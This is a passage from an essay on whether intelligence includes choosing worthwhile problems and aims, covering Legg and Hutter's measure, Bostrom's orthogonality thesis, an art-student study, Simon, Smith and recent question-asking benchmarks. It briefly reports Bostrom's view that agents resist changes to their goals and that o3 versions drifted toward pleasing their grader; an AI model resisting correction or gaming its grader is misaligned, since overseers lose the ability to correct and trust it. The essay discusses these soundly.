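Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/32. (Real ones need much longer programs.) An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other scores only about 0.094, even though its average reward is higher (0.75 rather than 0.5).

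Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that the measure rewards agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. For example, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. With equal weights, the second agent in the example would score higher, so even this definition of intelligence contains trade-off weights that somebody had to choose. The measure is also hard to apply because, as Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a program can only approximate it.

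The most important point for premise 1 is that the environment always determines what earns a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns $1 for each correct guess. An intelligent agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess, but it never has to decide whether guessing coins is worth doing. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent, but add that nobody could observe this intelligence, which would have no practical consequence.

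Their measure covers finding a better way to achieve an aim. If an environment rewarded agents for reducing complaints, an agent that thought of mirrors would outscore one that only compared motors. But the measure doesn't cover deciding whether complaints matter, because that is already built into the environment's rewards.

Psychologists' use of the word is less clear. Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first modern intelligence test, wrote that the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative". Legg and Hutter list this definition among those that resemble their own. But in ordinary speech, someone with good sense also knows what is worth doing, so Binet's definition fits premise 1 on either reading.

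### Clever agents with pointless goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separates intelligence from aims. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any person could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It would choose its subgoals very well, and would switch to a better counting method as soon as it thought of one.

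One objection is that such a machine would be intelligent enough to realise that counting sand is pointless. One of Bostrom's replies draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was right, the machine could believe that its goal was pointless and still pursue it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly and still be unable to understand them.

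Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side on that, but says the man could still be highly intelligent, since he might plan flawlessly so that all his operations fall on Tuesdays.

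The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Language models, for example, may pick up human aims along with human skills because they learn from human writing. Still, the possibility of a skilled planner with bad aims is enough to show that skill at planning does not guarantee good aims.

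Bostrom holds that a machine that sets itself a worthless problem lacks good aims but may still be intelligent. This follows partly from his definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. Someone who prefers a wider definition could agree with everything else he says about the machine on Boracay and still deny that it is intelligent.

### Art students who chose what to draw

The best-known evidence that finding a problem is a skill comes from a study in Chicago in the 1960s. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 male art students, all in their third or fourth year, produce a drawing each. Their 1971 paper on the study opens Csikszentmihalyi's collection *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014). Each student chose from 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat. He moved his choices to a second table,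 arranged them, and drew for as long as he liked.

Before each student started drawing, an observer recorded how many objects the student handled, how unusual his choices were, and how closely he explored the objects, for instance by folding the hat or looking through a prism. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them.

| Rating of the drawing | Correlation with exploration before drawing |
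|---|---|
| Originality | 0.54 |
| Overall aesthetic value | 0.40 |
| Craftsmanship | 0.28 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. With only 31 students, a correlation of 0.28 could easily be due to chance. The students who explored more made more original drawings, but not clearly more skilful ones. We would expect this if finding something to draw and drawing it well were partly separate abilities.

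The evidence has limits. The critics agreed only weakly with one another, and Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi warned against concluding that handling many objects causes originality. In his introduction to the collection, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. The 1971 results only partly support this. The time a drawing took to reach its final structure correlated with originality at only 0.08, although departing from the arrangement on the table correlated with it at 0.61.

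The students' later careers fit the theory too. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that those who had explored more were far more successful. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had given up art.

But the students' success as artists evidently depended on the art world's preferences as well as their own abilities. Freeman (1994), in *The Artists Project*, adds that gregarious people and those who could withstand the art world's pressures did better. In the wider group of students, the women had outscored the men on creativity tests. Eighteen years after graduation, none of those women was known professionally, while at least six of the men were becoming established.

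The ratings also depended on the values of the time. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi noted that in most periods people have thought originality hindered great work more than it helped. The students who found "better" problems had found ones that suited critics of the 1960s, so the study shows how people find original problems but not whether they should look for originality.

### A separate ability or more problem solving?

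Herbert Simon, who had argued that machines could structure ill structured problems, thought that scientists also find problems by ordinary problem solving. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) uses his first piece of research as an example. In 1935 he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities there. He had learned from economics to expect officials to spend each extra dollar wherever it did the most good. Nobody was doing this, and Simon couldn't see how anyone would weigh better activities against better-kept playgrounds. This gave him a new problem, how people decide when they can't calculate the best choice, and he was still working on it 52 years later.

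Simon attributes the discovery to surprise, because what he saw contradicted what he had learned. He had helped write KEKADA, a program that looks for an explanation whenever a result differs from its prediction. Everything in his account seems possible for a machine.

The account explains how work on one problem leads to another. Simon admits that it doesn't explain where the earlier problem came from, which in his case was his professor's research. It also left Milwaukee's problem unsolved. Simon could explain that officials disagreed because each department wanted more money for its own work. But whether a dollar should go to swings or to a sports coach still depended on what mattered to the people of Milwaukee.

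In a 1988 reply to Simon, Csikszentmihalyi criticised BACON, a program that had rediscovered scientific laws from data. Its programmers had given it data they already knew contained a regularity. He wrote that a reasonably bright school student could find the law under those conditions, and that nobody would call the student creative. The criticism of BACON was fair, but it would not apply to a system that chose its own data.

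Psychologists have also compared test scores to see whether finding problems is a separate ability. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (2021), Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues had 90 sixth-graders list uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, and then list problems at home, at school and elsewhere. The children's scores for uses explained 40–58% of the variation in their scores for problems. That suggests a shared ability, but both tests reward long and varied lists, and listing many problems doesn't show that a child can tell which are worth solving. Earlier studies found correlations from slightly negative to 0.75, and one that found 0.47 still concluded that the two abilities were independent.

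Simon and Csikszentmihalyi could both be right. Chess and cooking both use memory and planning, but people can be good at one and bad at the other. Similarly, finding problems may be a distinct skill that uses ordinary mental processes, in which case machines could learn it. This would support the argument's conclusion for choices like the mirrors, but not for deciding what to aim for.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

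Brian Cantwell Smith, of the University of Toronto, makes a stronger claim in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes two kinds of intelligence, *reckoning* and *judgement*. The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the "calculative rationality that computers excel at". The bookseller BookCurl's description of the book explains judgement as "deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Judgement in this sense is broader than deciding a case in which no agreed rule fixes the weights. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Smith thinks more computing power would not turn reckoning into judgement, because the barrier lies in how algorithms engage with the world.

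Smith holds that people sort the world into categories rather than finding it already sorted, and that someone with judgement takes responsibility for whether the categories fit. Boston's plan, for example, had no category for a six-year-old who finished school at 1:15 with nobody to collect her. A person who cares about the child may notice that this category is missing, whereas a program that only reckons will optimise over the categories it has.

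This example combines noticing an omission with caring about it. Noticing is an ability that machines have to some degree. A current language model can quickly list things that the planners of a bus timetable might have overlooked. Caring is harder to test, and it isn't obviously part of intelligence. A fraudster may understand exactly what an elderly victim fears and have no ethical commitment at all, and most people would see this as a moral failing more than a lack of intelligence.

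Smith could reply that people who care keep noticing things even when nobody rewards them for it. That is plausible, and we can check whether systems that learn only to score well overlook what the score leaves out. The versions of o3 that increasingly followed their grader's preferences behaved somewhat like this, but they don't show that every machine must.

### What tests the choice of a problem?

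If choosing a problem is a problem, it seems to need a solution test too. A school district could choose the trade-off weight that leads to the fewest complaints, but someone would have to decide that complaints matter more than, say, teenagers' sleep. A test for that decision would need another test, and so on without end.

One option is to take the goal as given, as Legg and Hutter do and as courts do when they apply a statute. People then know what the machine is supposed to achieve and whom to blame if the goal is bad. But this approach has no way to correct a bad goal, so Wiener's bottle factory would go on making bottles.

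Another is to stop at what people would endorse on reflection. The philosopher John Rawls described how someone can adjust their principles and their opinions about particular cases until they fit together. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. This is a sensible test for the smoker's request for cigarettes, but it works less well for a city, where two residents could reflect on a freeway for a year and still disagree. Where each ended up might depend on which arguments they heard first, and someone would also have to decide how much reflection was enough.

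People can also manage without any fixed stopping point. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing each plank while they stand on the others. People can revise their aims in the same way. San Francisco's officials looked at a timetable, disliked something in it, and changed what they were asking for, without testing all their aims at once. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

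This last picture describes people best, but it would be risky to copy in a powerful machine. Residents can object and vote when a city's aims drift in a bad direction, but they might not be able to correct a machine that way. A machine with fixed aims is also dangerous. Bostrom expects most agents to resist changes to their final goals, since an agent with new goals would be less likely to achieve its present ones. It is probably safest to give the machine a goal that people can revise without the machine trying to stop them.

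The regress supports premise 3, because solving can't supply the criterion at every level. At some point, somebody accepts a criterion without testing it further. But the regress applies to people as much as to machines, so it gives us no reason to think that people have a special faculty for choosing the right problem.

### Machines that ask and pose questions

Researchers can test whether machines can find good questions for a given purpose. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang built *QuestBench* (2025) from problems that each lack one necessary fact. For example, to work out Tom's change from a £10 note after he buys three pens, a model needs to ask what a pen costs. Leading models did well on school arithmetic, but on logic and planning problems they chose the right question only 40–50% of the time. They sometimes chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of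 the problem.

A model that doesn't ask about missing details has to guess them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average with the pieces, partly because the models guessed the missing details early and then relied on those guesses.

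Ordinary training may encourage a model to answer rather than ask a question, because raters often prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better result later. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead based the reward on how well the whole conversation was likely to go. In a study with 201 people, users' satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

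Newer models seem to have improved unevenly, to judge by the mixed reports on GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

Models can also invent problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model write coding problems and then try to solve them. The reward for writing a problem was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if all or none did. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75, and one solved in six earned 0.25. The model was given no problems written by people, but it did at least as well overall in coding and mathematics as comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. However, the researchers had decided what made a problem good, and their rule favoured problems that were hard enough to learn from, whether or not anyone needed the answers.

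Research questions are a more demanding test, because people want them to be important as well as difficult. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher beforehand. After seeing the results, they lowered their ratings of the model's ideas more than those of the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures. Evidently, an idea can seem original before anyone tries it and still be a poor choice of problem.

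That model dated from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. But in November 2026, Hall and Myers still found the newest models better at designing studies than at picking questions. The low scores in TASTE are consistent with this finding. The gap will probably narrow, since developers can train models on any kind of question that people can rate. A model could learn political scientists' standard for which questions are important, for example, but a funder would still have to decide whether to spend its money on elections or on famine.

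### What depends on the word "intelligence"

Part of the dispute disappears if people use a different word. Stuart Armstrong writes in *Arguing orthogonality published form* that "intelligence" has too many connotations, and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead. Bostrom's thesis is then that an efficient agent could have almost any goal, and Smith's is that efficiency doesn't amount to ethical commitment. Both theses can be true. Whether a superb planner with a pointless goal should be called intelligent is a question about usage, which no experiment on machines could answer. The answer also wouldn't decide what machines should do, since Weizenbaum saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become and still would not have let one judge.

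Other parts of the dispute are about how machines behave, and do not depend on what we call their abilities. Researchers can test whether a system notices that a brief leaves something out, and whether it asks before guessing. They can also study whether training a system to solve harder problems changes the aims it pursues. The results so far suggest that machines can learn to find useful questions, but that they do not automatically learn this by getting better at solving problems.

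The word "intelligence" causes most trouble when its meaning changes partway through an argument. If intelligence is defined to include choosing good aims, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would, by definition, choose them. But a machine's proofs or exam results can't show that it is intelligent in this sense, because they measure only how well it solves the problems people set. A city that wanted such a machine to choose the aims of its school timetable would need separate evidence of what the machine had learned to pursue.
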